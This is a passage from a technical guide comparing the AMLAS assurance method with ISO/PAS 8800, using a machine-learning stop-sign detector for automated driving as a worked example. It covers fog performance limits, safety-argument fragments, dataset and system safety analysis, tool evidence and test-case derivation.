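When an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of the input space, clause 9 requires the team to report this to the vehicle's developers. The fog analysis may have found such a case. The chosen model meets the mAP limit only up to a haze level of 0.5, but MLR2 applies to every level of fog, including "high". If "high" includes haze levels above 0.5, the model fails part of MLR2.

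Hawkins ends by suggesting that verification might lead the team to restrict the vehicle to a certain level of fog. He doesn't list the fog result as a known insufficiency. An invented entry might read:

> Above a haze level of 0.5 (visibility of about 120 metres), the detector's mAP is below 0.90. This affects every image taken in such fog. The vehicle team must either limit the speed so that the car can still stop if it detects an object later, or end automated driving before visibility falls below 120 metres.

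An AMLAS team could record much of this in the erroneous behaviour log [DD], but would also have to identify the affected inputs and send the entry to the vehicle's developers.

### The argument fragments

Hawkins builds the assurance argument in five fragments, which come after the allocated requirements, the ML safety requirements, the data, the chosen model and the verification respectively. The fragments follow the order of the first five AMLAS patterns. The people who create the verification data take no part in development, as claim G5.2 requires. The fog analysis provides test results and formal proofs for G5.3 and G5.4.

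The main departure from AMLAS is that no fragment corresponds to the deployment pattern. Hawkins says the fragments together form the complete argument for the ML component. In AMLAS, this argument would leave G6.1, the deployment claim, unsupported. It would also fall short of ISO/PAS 8800, because clause 10 requires the team to evaluate differences between the development computer and the car's computer, and clause 12 requires tests of the integrated system.

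Annex B of ISO/PAS 8800 contains an example argument. In the final draft of August 2024, ISO describes it as a pattern for supervised machine learning. Like AMLAS, it uses assurance claim points, but its three example claim points attach to an assumption, a strategy and a piece of evidence instead of to the model and the data.

The stop-sign team could copy this by adding a claim point to assumption A1.1 and explaining there why it trusts the car's hazard analysis, which the AMLAS pattern assumes is correct. The annex is only informative, so a team can add such points to its AMLAS argument without switching to the ISO pattern.

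### What to add to a complete AMLAS safety case

**Safety analysis** is the largest technical addition. Stage 3 of AMLAS starts from the properties that good data should have. The dataset safety analysis in clause 11 works in the other direction, from a possible defect in the data to its cause and its effect on the safety requirements. For the stop-sign detector, one line of the analysis could be:

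| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Defect | Every image with heavy rain is artificial |
| Cause | The collection team drove only in summer |
| Possible effect | The detector misses signs seen through drops on the lens and fails MLR2 |
| Countermeasure | Collect images on wet winter roads |
| Measure of success | The miss rate in real heavy rain is no higher than in artificial rain |

Mickle and Nelson place this analysis before the dataset requirements so that the team can include the countermeasures in those requirements. A team that has already finished Stage 3 can do the analysis afterwards and add any new requirements to [L].

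Clause 13 calls for a similar analysis of the AI system. Annex E demonstrates one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts define the scope, diagram which parts of the system control others, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and look for scenarios that would cause them. For the stop-sign car, one unsafe action is to keep driving at 45 mph when a stop sign is 67 metres ahead. In one scenario, the detector finds the sign at 78 metres, but the object database is full and discards it, a failure that tests of the model alone would not reveal.

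**Tools** need their own evidence under clause 15. The team can list every framework, script and labelling program, and record what errors each could introduce and how someone would notice them. But ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidance on software tools that themselves use AI, so a team that uses generative AI to alter images, as Hawkins does, has to justify how many of the results it checks and who checks them.

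**Further safety requirements** may also be necessary. AMLAS requires [H] to cover performance and robustness, whereas Mickle and Nelson reproduce a list of 12 safety-related properties from Annex D, including predictability, maintainability and resistance to changes in the data over time. For each property, the team should record either a requirement or a reason for leaving it out. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes cybersecurity from its scope, but its considerations for safety requirements include deliberate attacks such as defaced stop signs. MLR2 covers damaged signs, but not necessarily stickers designed to fool the detector.

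In another example from Mickle and Nelson, the probability that a system misses a nearby pedestrian twice in succession must be below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The input space may be too complex for this probability to be calculated, so they replace the requirement with two others. The network must produce no such pair of misses in 10⁸ hours of driving, and the evidence must include enough different types of pedestrian.

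The example improves on SR1 by counting successive misses, but 10⁸ hours is about 11,400 years of continuous driving. By the reasoning used in Stage 5, three million hours without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence. Even that is a lot of driving for one project, so the project would have to get most of its evidence from simulation or make a less demanding claim that other sensors support.

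ISO/PAS 8800 fills the gap that AMLAS leaves at G6.3 for operation. Clause 14 covers field data, evaluating risk in the field, countermeasures, and retraining, validating and approving a new model. It also calls for the team to re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically, and this should include checking the assumptions behind the numbers. In the stop-sign example, the limit of one missed sign in 200 is based on a car meeting 200 signs per 1,000 miles. If fleet data shows 400, a detector that exactly meets the limit misses two signs per 1,000 miles, twice the tolerable number.

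The remaining work is mostly for the wider vehicle project. The safety case should refer to the ISO 26262 evidence on hardware faults, such as tests showing that the computer detects a corrupted weight. Under clause 7, the team should also appoint someone to plan the safety work and decide who evaluates the argument, since AMLAS assigns neither task.

### What AMLAS offers a team that starts from ISO/PAS 8800

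A carmaker should usually plan its project around ISO/PAS 8800, because the specification fits the company's existing ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 work. AMLAS is most useful within clauses 8 to 12. It breaks the work into activities with inputs and outputs, process detail that ISO chose not to prescribe. The AMLAS guidance is free, and SMIRK's developers have published a full safety case that newcomers can study.

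The specification's test requirements show how the two can work together. Clause 12 requires the team to derive test cases with suitable methods from ISO 26262, and three of these correspond to work in AMLAS:

| Method from ISO 26262 | AMLAS equivalent for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Equivalence classes: group inputs that should behave alike | The cells of the coverage grid from Stage 3 |
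| Boundary values: test at the edges of each range | Signs at 80 metres, or with half their area hidden |
| Error guessing: use experience to predict failures | The combination of fog, low light and a hidden sign that experts suggested |

Each test case also needs pass and fail criteria. For MLR1, the team has to either treat the whole set of images as one test case or define a separate criterion for each approach to a sign.

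The team should keep a single assurance argument, because separate AMLAS and Annex B diagrams will soon refer to different versions of the same test results. The team can use the AMLAS patterns and label each artefact with its ISO name as well, so that [Z], for example, also serves as the main part of the AI system verification report.

A team with time for only one AMLAS pattern should choose the requirements pattern. Clause 9 requires a justification that the refined requirements achieve the allocated ones, and the pattern puts that justification (J2.1) beside the claims it supports. In the use case, J2.1 would have to include the unpublished calculation that links an mAP of 0.90 to SR1–SR3.
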